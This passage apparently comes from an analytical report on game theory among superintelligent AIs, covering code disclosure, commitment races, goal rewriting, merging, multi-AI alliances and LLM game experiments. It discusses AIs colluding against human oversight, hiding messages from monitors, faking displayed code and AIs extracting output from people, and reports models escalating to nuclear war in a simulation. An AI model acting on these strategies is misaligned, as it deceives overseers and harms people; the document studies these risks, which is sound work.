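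### Fake code and one-sided reading

All of this assumes that the code an AI shows is the code it runs. An AI could show its rival a cooperative program and then run a different one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists proving that the two match as one of the main practical obstacles.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a player can always change its behaviour without changing what its rival sees, it must be making its best reply in the ordinary game in any equilibrium where neither side randomises. This is because the rival can't reward or punish a change it can't detect. If both players can do this, the only such equilibria are those of the ordinary game, so reading code adds none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such player is enough to ruin cooperation, because it will defect and the other should then defect too.

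Whether AIs can read each other's code matters most when one is much more capable than the other. The leader might understand the follower's code completely, while the follower couldn't make sense of the leader's. Only the follower could then make believable promises. The leader might make its own promises believable by handing the decision to a much simpler program that the follower could check, but the follower would also need to know that the leader couldn't override the program.

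Being the only side whose code is readable can hurt or help. In matching pennies, the readable player loses every round unless it tosses a real coin when it moves. But readable code may help a player make its threats believable, if the code shows that it has no way to back down.

AIs may be able to cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program imperfect information about its opponent and measured how much uncertainty this removed. Cautious programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that the opponent was of a kind they would cooperate with. With one type of information, all of them ended up defecting when it removed 47% of the uncertainty, and all cooperated when it removed 48%. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed much less information, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact numbers apply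 only to these toy programs, but a sharp threshold would mean that a small improvement in hiding one's code could end cooperation.

### Telling a rival only what it needs to know

An AI may have good reasons to keep its code secret. Suppose two AIs are competing for a prize worth 100, and the follower is stronger than the leader thinks and would win a fight half the time. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so a fight is worth 40 to each. If the follower could prove its strength by revealing its code, they might agree to split the prize 50/50. But if the code also revealed a weak point that the leader could use to do 15 units of damage, the follower would end up with 35, so it does better to keep its code secret and risk a fight.

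DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse a similar case, in which a country can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also find its weak point. They propose conditional disclosure, in which each side uses a program that reveals that side's secrets only if the rival's program will do the same and then keep to an agreed deal. Otherwise, the program withholds the secrets and punishes the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that there is then always an equilibrium with a deal that no one could improve on without making someone worse off. In the example, both sides get 50 instead of 40.

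A rival may learn an AI's secrets by reading the program that guards them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what the original AIs' programs allow, such as the terms of the deal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. The AIs could do this without an outside judge, but both would have to trust the box. A more capable AI might smuggle information out in a way its rival had never thought of.

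### The race to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause fights. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, can no longer swerve. The other driver now has to swerve or crash, so whoever commits first wins.

A weaker AI could use the same trick. In the earlier example of a leader with a 99% chance of winning, the follower had no credible threat, because a fight was worth −9 to it. But the follower could first rewrite itself, visibly and permanently, so that it will fight unless it gets 10. The leader would then get 90 by giving in and 89 by fighting, so it would give in.

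The follower still can't get more than 11, and in the swamping case it would gain nothing from a commitment. But if the follower could destroy everything, a fight would be worth nothing to the leader, and the follower could demand almost the whole prize. So a commitment can improve a weak AI's terms, but only if the AI can already do some harm.

Committing early takes less ability than winning a fight. An AI could bind itself before a more capable rival existed, so the rival would face a commitment already made. This pressures every AI to commit before it has had time to think or learn what others have done, a situation called a commitment race. Such a race makes AIs more likely to make incompatible demands and fight over them.

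The other side also has to see the commitment clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight errors in observing the first move can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose binding itself lowers the follower's payoff by 1. A leader that was already sure the follower had bound itself would dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error and still offer 10. The follower could then gain 1 by not binding itself, and a leader that expected this would offer nothing. The argument is weaker if the leader is unsure what the follower will do, because the leader then has a reason to take the signs seriously.

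### Refusing to give in

A capable AI might refuse to give in to such commitments. If the follower can predict that the leader will fight anyway, the follower makes no threat, because binding itself would leave it with −9 instead of 0. The leader then keeps 100.

A leader that refuses loses out when followers bind themselves anyway, either by mistake or because they committed before they could predict its response. In the example, a leader that always gives in gets 90, while one that always refuses gets 100 when the follower makes no threat and 89 when it does. The leader should therefore refuse unless more than about 91% of followers would bind themselves anyway. If the follower instead demands 50 and could destroy everything, that threshold falls to 50%.

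Greater intelligence doesn't clearly decide who gives way. The leader's refusal to give way is a commitment too, and it deters only rivals that can predict it. A very simple machine programmed to fight unless it gets 10 will do so whatever the leader plans, so being less capable may be an advantage here.

AIs could also agree in advance on what to do if their commitments clash. Clifton suggests a series of fallback procedures, each used if the one before it fails. He also describes surrogate goals, where an AI takes a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what it really cares about. Rivals could then threaten to do the harmless thing instead, and little would be lost if they carried out the threat. AIs would have to adopt either idea before making commitments that rule it out.

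### Rewriting one's own goals

AIs could make promises and threats believable by changing what they want. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises a person, Alice, a reward for helping it. Suppose the AI values her help at 10 and the reward at 3. Once Alice has helped, the AI gains by keeping the reward, so she doesn't trust the promise and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to break its word, Alice helps. Judged by its original goals, the AI ends up with 7 instead of nothing.

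An AI could make its threats believable in the same way, by giving itself a desire for revenge. It could also protect itself from blackmail by making itself hate giving in. This is one way the leader in the previous example could credibly refuse the follower's demands.

An AI normally has good reason to keep its goals. An AI that wants paperclips won't choose to want thumbtacks instead, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues therefore expect deliberate changes mainly when an AI expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly see.

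Whether these conditions hold depends on how strong the competition is. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful to keep its goals, since it doesn't need anyone's trust. An AI with a few strong rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. If thousands of AIs were competing and barely surviving, each might have to keep giving up a little more of its original goals to deal better with the others, until all of them wanted nearly the same things. In the paper's story, an AI that once cared only about paperclips survives, but paperclips become only a small percentage of what it cares about.

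Rivals may also doubt that the change is permanent, since the AI could have hidden a mechanism that restores its old goals once it is safe. In the same story, the AI worries that it has done this to itself and erased the memory, and it uses a lot of computing power to search its own code. The ability to change goals can also weaken an AI's reputation, because a long record of honesty is weak evidence of how it will act if its goals might be different tomorrow.

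### Merging

Wei Dai has suggested that AIs could merge instead of promising to respect each other's goals. Two rivals would jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals. Each would check the successor's design and then hand over its resources, after which neither rival would be left to break the deal.

In the earlier example of a shift in power, an AI with even odds of winning today attacked because its chance would soon fall to 0.2. Each side could expect only 40 from that war. If they instead merged into a successor that divided the prize equally, each would get 50. The declining AI would not have to rely on its rival's promise, because the rival would no longer exist as a separate system.

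To merge, the AIs must specify their own goals precisely and confirm that the successor will pursue them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligences could probably do this, though people can't yet do it for human goals. The essay concedes that each AI might try to sabotage the joint project to make the successor favour that AI's goals. It suggests that the AIs might be able to use cryptography to approve the successor only if its goals were as claimed. Handing over resources in small steps would also reduce what either side could gain by cheating.

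The weights aren't simply shares of the prize. Suppose the successor gives a weight of 0.6 to A's goals and 0.4 to B's, and has 100 units of resources to spend. The result depends on how much each AI values extra resources:

| How each AI values resources | Resources spent on A's goals | Resources spent on B's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit is worth as much as the last | 100 | 0 |
| Value grows with the square root | About 69 | About 31 |
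| Value grows with the logarithm | 60 | 40 |

In the first row, a unit spent on A's goals always adds more to the weighted total, so B gets nothing. B would reject this merger and demand a fixed share of resources or a lottery. The AIs would also have to agree on a common scale for measuring their goals, since doubling the numbers that represent B's goals has the same effect as doubling B's weight.

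The AIs would still compete over these weights when they bargain. Neither would accept a merger worth less to it than fighting, so the weights depend on each side's chance of winning and what each would lose in a war. In the example where fighting is worth 60 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker, and value grows with the logarithm of resources, the stronger side's weight would have to be between 0.6 and 0.8. This range assumes each side could be sure of getting those amounts by fighting. If the outcome were uncertain, an AI that valued resources this way would accept less to avoid the risk of a war. Each AI would also have a reason to arm before the talks or exaggerate its willingness to fight.

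A strategic game between AIs can end in a merger that leaves only one AI. Someone who saw only the merged AI might conclude that the strongest had simply won, even if the merged AI spent 40% of its resources on the weaker AI's goals.

### Would superintelligences act as one?

Some people expect superintelligences to cooperate so well that humans would in effect face a single opponent. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against setting AIs to watch each other. They compare this to a few children trying to rule a city of sociopaths by rewarding those who inform on plotters. The sociopaths may hate each other, but together they could seize all the treasure and divide it among themselves.

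Suppose two AIs could take a prize of 100 from humans and split it equally. If neither informs on the other, they have a 90% chance of success, so each expects 45. If humans offer 5 for informing, an AI should inform only if it thinks the chance of its partner staying silent is below about 11%. Humans could offer more, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AIs working for rewards would look especially hard for ways to collude just before humans gained permanent control.

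One argument for this view relies on an unusual approach to decisions. As AIs get better at reasoning, they may reason more alike. An AI might then expect similar AIs to make the same decision it does, and cooperate for that reason. They could reach an agreement this way without communicating.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* treats this argument as plausible but unnecessary, because powerful groups that hate each other have often joined forces against weaker ones. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The colonisers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so they discover its plan and make each other better offers. AIs could likewise exchange many proposals in the time a human took to make one, and describe their deals much more precisely.

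These comparisons are better evidence that AIs would ally against outsiders than that the allies would keep peace among themselves. European powers divided up other people's land and still fought each other. Two AIs that joined forces against humans would have to divide the gains, and each one's share would probably depend on what it could do alone. They might look like a single agent to outsiders even while they bargained hard with each other.

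A commenter on the essay questions whether the alliance would exclude humans. AIs that partly share human goals might side with humans, and AIs with other goals might form a rival group only because they had to. The commenter compares this rival group to the Axis powers, which would probably have fought each other if they had won. This argument holds only if some AIs share human goals to a useful extent, and the essay assumes that none do.

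The argument from similar reasoning also has limits, because two AIs can reason identically and still choose differently if one is ahead and the other is behind. A leader that could win without losses wouldn't expect to gain anything from restraint, since the follower couldn't attack anyway. Better reasoning also wouldn't settle whether to split the gains 80/20 or 60/40, unless there is a rule for dividing them that every good reasoner would accept, and nobody has shown that such a rule exists.

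### When do several AIs count as one player?

Even copies of the same AI may not act as one player. If every copy wants as many paperclips in the world as possible, they all want the same thing and have no reason to fight over which copy makes them. But if each copy wants to protect itself or increase its own reward, they want different things despite having identical code, and could compete as fiercely as unrelated AIs.

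Copies that want the same thing can still fail to act together. They may know different things, and if they can't communicate, two of them might attack the same target and leave another target alone. But none of them gains by making these failures worse, so a game model can usually treat them as one player with imperfect communication.

AIs that merely reason alike are a harder case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose an AI thinks its rival will make the same choice as it does with probability s, whichever choice it makes. If it counts its own choice as evidence about its rival's, it expects 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − s) from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above two thirds. Under standard game theory this reasoning is wrong, because changing one's own choice doesn't change the other player's. Even if both AIs accept it and cooperate, they remain two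 players with different goals and would still disagree about how to split a prize.

A group therefore counts as one player for a particular decision if no member could better achieve its own goals by leaving the group's plan. Two AIs might pass this test while they were allied against humans and fail it once they had won. Copies that passed at first could also fail later if they learned from different experiences and their goals drifted apart. After a merger, the successor would be one player only if both predecessors had handed everything over. If one of them had kept a hidden copy and enough hardware to run it, there would still be two players.

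## Does it matter if there are more than two rivals?

In most of the examples so far, each AI has had only one rival. With three or more AIs, each also has to choose whom to fight, whom to join and whom to leave alone. The strongest may then have poor prospects because the others unite against it, or it may win because they fail to unite.

### Three shooters

A truel is a duel between three people. *Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999) describes one in which Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%. They draw lots for the order, then take turns firing single shots until only one is alive. Each can aim wherever he likes.

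Jones does best by firing into the air while both of the others are alive. If he killed Brown, Smith would kill him on the next shot. If he killed Smith, Brown would shoot next, and Jones would survive only one time in nine. If he misses on purpose, Smith and Brown aim at each other, because each would rather face Jones afterwards. Jones then always gets the first shot at the survivor.

Smith and Brown are equally likely to fire first because the order is drawn by lot. If Smith fires first, he kills Brown. If Brown fires first, he kills Smith 80% of the time, and otherwise Smith kills him. Smith therefore wins this part of the fight with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and Brown with probability 0.4.

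Jones then has the first shot in an ordinary duel. Against Smith, he wins half the time, because a miss is fatal. Against Brown, both might miss, which puts them back where they started. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, shows that a player who fires first with accuracy x against an opponent with accuracy y wins with probability

x / (x + y − xy)

For Jones against Brown, this is 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9. The chances of surviving the whole truel are:

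- Jones: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 5/9 = 47/90, or about 52%
- Smith: 0.6 × 1/2 = 27/90, or 30%
- Brown: 0.4 × 4/9 = 16/90, or about 18%

### Which rules help the weakest?

Jones gains from being able to miss on purpose. If he had to shoot at Smith on every turn, his chance of winning would fall to about 45%, with Brown on 31% and Smith on 24%. *Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) simulated truels with many combinations of accuracy. The weakest player was the most likely to win in far more of these combinations when it fired into the air than when it aimed at the strongest.

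The order of firing matters too. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral choose a survivor at random to fire each shot. Jones can no longer secure the next shot by missing, so he aims at Smith. Jones is still the favourite, but only just, with a 36% chance of winning against 35% for Brown and 29% for Smith.

The weakest player also has to be dangerous. If Jones hit only 10% of the time under the original rules, he would survive 11% of the time and Smith 54%. An AI that can't hurt anyone gains little from a fight between its rivals, because the winner can defeat it afterwards.

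Jones's advantage also disappears if Smith and Brown can make a pact. The table uses the random firing order and assumes that Jones always aims at Smith. Each cell gives the chances for Smith, Brown and Jones, in that order.

| | Brown aims at Smith | Brown aims at Jones |
|---|---|---|
| **Smith aims at Brown** | 29%, 35%, 36% | 48%, 29%, 23% |
| **Smith aims at Jones** | 24%, 54%, 22% | 43%, 48%, 8% |

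Smith and Brown both do much better if they agree to shoot Jones first. But each does better still by breaking the agreement, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Amengual and Toral rule out pacts. Superintelligences that could bind themselves to a pact might keep it, and the weakest would then be eliminated first.

Being a worse shot can be an advantage. In Ferguson's model, three players choose their accuracies one after another before a three-way duel with a random firing order. The first chooses 50% and wins about 25% of the time, the second chooses 100% and wins about 33%, and the third chooses slightly less than 50% and wins about 42%. An AI might likewise gain by limiting its growth or hiding its strength while a stronger rival draws the attacks. But in another version, where the least accurate player fires first and the most accurate last, the player who chooses perfect accuracy has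 the best chance of winning.

A strategy that works against one rival can fail against two. *Strategic tradeoffs in competitor dynamics on adaptive networks* models competitors that divide their effort between defending the parts of a network they hold and attacking their rivals' parts. In this model, an even division is best against a single opponent, but it leads to extinction against two opponents that both put more effort into attack.

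### Joining against the strongest, or joining it

In international relations, a weak state "balances" when it joins others against the strongest state and "bandwagons" when it joins the strongest. Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, have power of 5, 3 and 3 and compete for a prize worth 100. The side with more power wins the whole prize.

A, the most powerful AI, would beat either rival alone. But B and C together have 6, so if they unite, A gets nothing. The contest is therefore still strategic, because the result depends on whether B and C join forces.

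B and C still have to divide the prize of 100. If they plan to take 50 each, A can offer B 60 to change sides. C would then get nothing, so it might offer B 70, or offer A more than the 40 it would keep under its deal with B. No division ends these offers. Since any two AIs can win together, a division would be safe only if every pair had the full 100 between them. The three pairs would then have 300 in total, which counts each AI twice, so the AIs would need 150, and there is only 100.

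If two of the AIs can sign a binding deal, the first pair to sign decides the outcome. A's extra power doesn't help it much here, since any pair can win.

If the winning partners can't bind themselves to an agreement, they may fight each other next. The table shows B's chance of ending up with everything, using the ratio form from the earlier section on contests and assuming that nobody gains or loses power along the way.

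| Decisiveness | All three fight at once | B joins A, then fights A | B joins C, then fights C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 21% | 23% | 30% |
| 5 | 7% | 7% | 36% |

When decisiveness is 1, alliances make no difference to B. In more decisive contests, B does better by balancing (allying with C against the stronger rival), mainly because C would be much less dangerous to face afterwards.

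Bandwagoning makes sense when the balancing side would probably lose anyway and the strongest rival can make a binding promise. Suppose A has 10 instead of 5, and decisiveness is 5. B and C together would beat A only 7% of the time, so each could expect less than 4 from balancing. If A makes B a binding offer of 5, B should accept. A gains too, because it expects to keep about 95 instead of 93. Since A needs only one of them, B and C might bid each other down to even less.

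### Does power spread or concentrate in large groups?

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024, presented at the 2025 American Economic Association conference) extends the earlier model of competing family lines to groups of any size, with a new prize in each generation. The extended model has three kinds of stable outcome: everyone has equal power, a small group shares all the power equally, or one player has it all.

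As with two players, the gaps between players at the start determine the outcome. If two of three players begin close together and well ahead of the third, only those two keep building. Two leading AIs could leave a third behind this way without attacking it.

Equal power also becomes unstable once the group is large enough. If N players have equal power, a little more power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate

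λ × (N − 1) / N²

where λ is the decisiveness of the contest. Suppose the prize is worth 100, λ is 0.1 and it costs 1 per round to maintain each unit of power. The last unit is worth 2.5 to each of two players, 1.09 to each of eight and 0.99 to each of nine. Eight equal players therefore keep all their power, but with nine it isn't worth the cost. A dictator or a small ruling group can last however large the group is, provided that the limit on how much power a player can hold is high enough.

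This result is some evidence against the idea that having many AIs would keep power spread out. But Papazyan's players act alone, so the weak can't unite against a dictator. The players also live for only one period. Some AIs might be very patient, and Papazyan notes that equal power becomes the only stable outcome among very patient players, because they make sacrifices for a limited time to build up power and then benefit from it forever.

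Dorraki and colleagues cite a similar result about companies. If companies value future profits highly enough, each concentrates on fighting its strongest rival. The strong companies then shrink, the weak ones grow, and all of them survive.

Greater decisiveness also helps players stay equal in Papazyan's model. If λ were 0.2, eighteen players could stay equal. But in Hirshleifer's model, rivals can coexist only if decisiveness is low. The models differ because Papazyan's winners take a new prize each time without reducing the losers' power. If superintelligences could seize each other's chips, Hirshleifer's model would probably be the better guide.

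### Would rivals take less from humans?

Having a rival might also affect how an AI treats people. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that is too strong for any government to punish and cares nothing for humans, but wants something they produce, such as zinc. Equally strong rivals control other areas, and people can move some of their production there.

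In each period, the AI can steal everything or skim off a smaller amount. If it ever steals everything, people move some of their production away for good. Let S be what the AI gets from stealing, s what it gets in each later period after people leave, and T what it gets in each period from skimming. The AI skims if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is its discount factor, the present value to it of one unit received a period later. For example, if S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI skims if δ is at least two thirds. At 0.9, skimming is worth 400 in total and stealing only 190. At 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing 110.

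If the AIs collude, people have nowhere better to go. Thompson's condition for restraint stays the same, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything have less incentive to produce, so a patient AI still taxes them instead of taking everything. Its restraint then depends entirely on its patience and its need for human output.

Thompson uses the same symbol for what an AI takes with and without competition, so the model can't show how much worse collusion would be for people. A simple example suggests that the difference could be large. Suppose the people under each of two AIs produce 100 if their AI takes nothing, and 1 less for every percentage point of their output that it takes. If competition keeps the rate at 10%, they produce 90, lose 9 and keep 81. If the AIs agree on the rate that brings in the most, 50%, people produce 50 and keep 25, and each AI gets 25 instead of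 9.

Each AI would also have a reason to cheat, because if it cut its rate to 40% and everyone switched to it, it would collect 48. Companies that fix prices have the same problem, but AIs that can bind themselves or inspect each other's code might solve it more easily.

The most important assumption is that T is larger than s, so the AI gets more from people as producers than it could get after robbing them. If it could use their land and power stations to make 50 per period for itself, stealing would be better than skimming 40, however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that even an AI better than people at everything may gain by leaving simple work to them and using its own computing power for harder tasks. That explains why an AI might want human labour, but not why it would leave people the land and energy they need to live.

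Having more rivals isn't always better for people either. If many AIs can rob the same people, none of them has much reason to leave anything for later, because another AI might take it. Thompson suggests that people could then produce just enough to live on and make more only if an AI paid in advance. But an AI that could force people to work wouldn't have to pay them.

### Can many AIs keep one another in check?

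The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, argues that we should avoid building a single dominant AI. If each AI is only a small part of the world, it gains from a system of voluntary trade that lets it use the others' skills. The others can also act together against any AI that breaks the rules. The chapter compares this to the US Constitution, which gives institutions limited powers and opposing aims so that none has to be trustworthy.

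The weaker AIs might not need to match the strongest to resist it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that it usually takes less time to find a way to resist a breakthrough than to dominate the world with it. Wu's main example is nuclear weapons, which did not give the US control of the world, but that example comes from human states. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower is safe only if its lag behind the leader plus the time it needs to defend itself is less than the time the leader needs to attack.

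Foresight concedes that these checks could fail if one AI became nearly as powerful as everyone else combined. Even the belief that this was about to happen could give the others a reason to attack first.

The weaker AIs might also fail to act together when they are strong enough to win. Suppose each of ten weaker AIs would lose 20 units of resources if the leader won, and any five of them could stop it by using 15 units each. An AI gains by joining only if exactly four others join. If fewer do, the leader still wins, and if more do, the AI's help isn't needed. All ten might therefore stay out, even though five of them could save the group 200 units by using 75.

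AIs might also cooperate too well. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to Foresight's book, points out that the US Constitution depends on politicians having a limited ability to collude. If AIs can make deals or merge as easily as the previous section suggested they might, they could keep each other in check and still treat humans as an unchecked government would. The post compares people to cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them but can't stop humans from cooperating to have them spayed.

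Foresight also raises the risk of collusion. It describes an experiment in which one AI hid insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather, and another AI understood the hidden message.

One way to prevent collusion, which the post takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, is to have different AIs propose and criticise answers, giving each AI no memory of earlier tasks and only the information its task requires. A single honest critic could then expose a plot. If each critic had a 90% chance of staying silent, ten independent critics would all stay silent about 35% of the time, and thirty about 4%. But if the critics were copies of one model that always made the same choice, the chance of them all staying silent would be 90%, however many there were. The post estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent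 advice.

### When are there too many for game theory?

Game theory is most useful when one AI's choice noticeably affects what the others should do. In a contest with a decisiveness of 1, suppose three AIs have equal resources and one of them doubles its own. The other two AIs' chances of winning each fall from 33% to 25%, so both have to consider how to respond. If there are 1,000 equal AIs and one doubles its resources, the others' chances each fall only from 0.1% to 0.0999%, a change they can ignore.

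When there are many AIs, it makes more sense to study the whole population. Market models suit AIs that mostly trade, because each can take prices as given. Evolutionary models suit AIs that grow or disappear according to how well their methods work. Suppose one type of AI makes up 1% of the population and grows by 10% a year, while all the others grow by 5%. After 100 years, it makes up about 51%. Power can therefore become concentrated even if no AI plans against another.

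There can be far fewer rivals than AIs, though. If a thousand AIs formed three alliances that each acted as one, the contest would have three sides, and the smallest alliance might do best by staying out of the fight. The number of rivals could also shrink over time as some types of AI grew and others died out. Market or evolutionary models might then describe the early years well, and game theory the later ones.

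## What have AI systems done so far when set against one another?

Researchers have set language models against one another in repeated games, simulated wars and markets. None of these models is a superintelligence, and the gaps in ability between them are probably tiny compared with the gap between two superintelligences months apart in development. Their contests can still test two claims behind swamping, that the stronger system always wins and that nothing the weaker one does affects the result.

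The experimenters' rules, though, usually guarantee both models a turn. A model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can't switch off its opponent, and a model haggling over a car can always walk away. These experiments can show how much skill matters within a game, but not whether a leading superintelligence would leave its rival able to compete.

### Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds.

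That probability largely determines how a sensible player should behave. Take an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a strategy called Grim Trigger. If we ignore the 30-round limit, these are the average points from a match against it:

| Chance that each round is the last | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
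| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of twelve players: ten simple programs, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. All 24 agents played one another over five phases, and between phases the high scorers gained copies and the low scorers lost them. Two tournaments used basic models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and four used more advanced ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). One of those four kept an agent that played at random in the population throughout.

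| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate | Gemini copies at end | OpenAI copies at end | Largest group at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Basic, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Advanced, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Advanced, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 | All equal (2) |
| Advanced, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
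| Advanced, 10%, random agent kept in | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |

In these tournaments, general ability mattered less than a method suited to the game. The language models rarely came first, even though they are generally far more capable than the simple programs. In the advanced 10% tournament, they ranked sixth and seventh of twelve by points per move. The Bayesian program did best in population terms. It continually updates its estimate of which of four simple strategies its opponent is using, then plays the best reply.

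Basic and advanced models never played each other, so these tournaments don't show whether a newer model would beat an older one, but their results against the same ten programs can be compared. At both 10% and 25%, the advanced versions scored 4% to 10% more per move than the basic ones, but only OpenAI's gained a copy. Rounding may have hidden some of the improvement, since a player with two copies normally needed a score about 12% above average to gain a third. Each tournament also ran only once, so luck could explain some of the differences.

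The advanced Gemini did better against some opponents and worse against others. In the 10% tournaments, its average score per match rose from 29 to 38 against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't, but fell from 25 to 22 against Grim Trigger. Gemini still defected now and then, and Grim Trigger responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match.

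The most lopsided result came when each round had a 75% chance of ending the match, so that a match lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. The two had done about equally well in the other tournaments, so a gap in general ability is a poor explanation. OpenAI's model would probably have lasted longer if it had defected too. By the end, Gemini had taken over the population, but nearly every move was a defection worth 1 point, so everyone did badly.

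The models also explained each move in writing, and one mistake suggests that these explanations affected their choices. In the 75% tournament, a Gemini agent wrongly calculated that a match would last four rounds on average. It concluded that cooperation was worthwhile and cooperated, which Gemini almost never did under those conditions.

The seventh tournament had four copies each of Gemini, OpenAI's model, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player, with a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating again 63% of the time after a rival had exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three. Claude's forgiveness did it little harm because most of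 its opponents also tended to cooperate.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives wins and losses, excluding games against copies.

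| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the oldest of the three models but had the best overall record. The ranking changed completely when the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If its wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Payne notes that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

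Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game even though it had the stronger nuclear arsenal (57 to 43). It repeatedly said it would show restraint and then did, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. As in the contest models, its greater resources didn't help because it was unwilling to commit them.

Under a deadline, the same model became much more aggressive. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns before launching a large nuclear attack on the 19th, when Gemini had predicted only a conventional one. (The simulation sometimes made actions more extreme by accident, and it turned this attack into all-out nuclear war.)

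In both games, the losing side's choice decided the outcome, which couldn't happen under swamping. But Payne's rules gave both countries nuclear weapons from the start. A superintelligence with a large enough lead might disable such weapons before its rival could use them.

The models were also reluctant to back down. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. After nuclear threats or attacks, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. This seems to count against the idea that a losing AI would surrender early in exchange for better terms, but the models had little to gain from compromise because every game ended with a winner and a loser. Some of the instructions also told a leader that the opportunity might not come again. AIs that could keep part of a prize by conceding early might behave very differently.

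### How much does a stronger negotiator gain?

Both sides can gain from a negotiation, so a weaker model can do worse than its opponent and still benefit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets for the buyer, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

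To measure the effect of a gap in ability, the study treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared its deals with weaker models to its deals with itself, using the 39 cases in which every pairing reached an agreement.

| Buyer | Seller | Average price compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
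| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower |

The stronger model gained every time, but it never took everything. Weak sellers received about 9.5% less on average. This could still have a large effect on profit. If a seller pays $80 for something it would normally sell for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts its profit from $20 to $10.50. The prices are averaged in dollars, so houses count for far more than phones.

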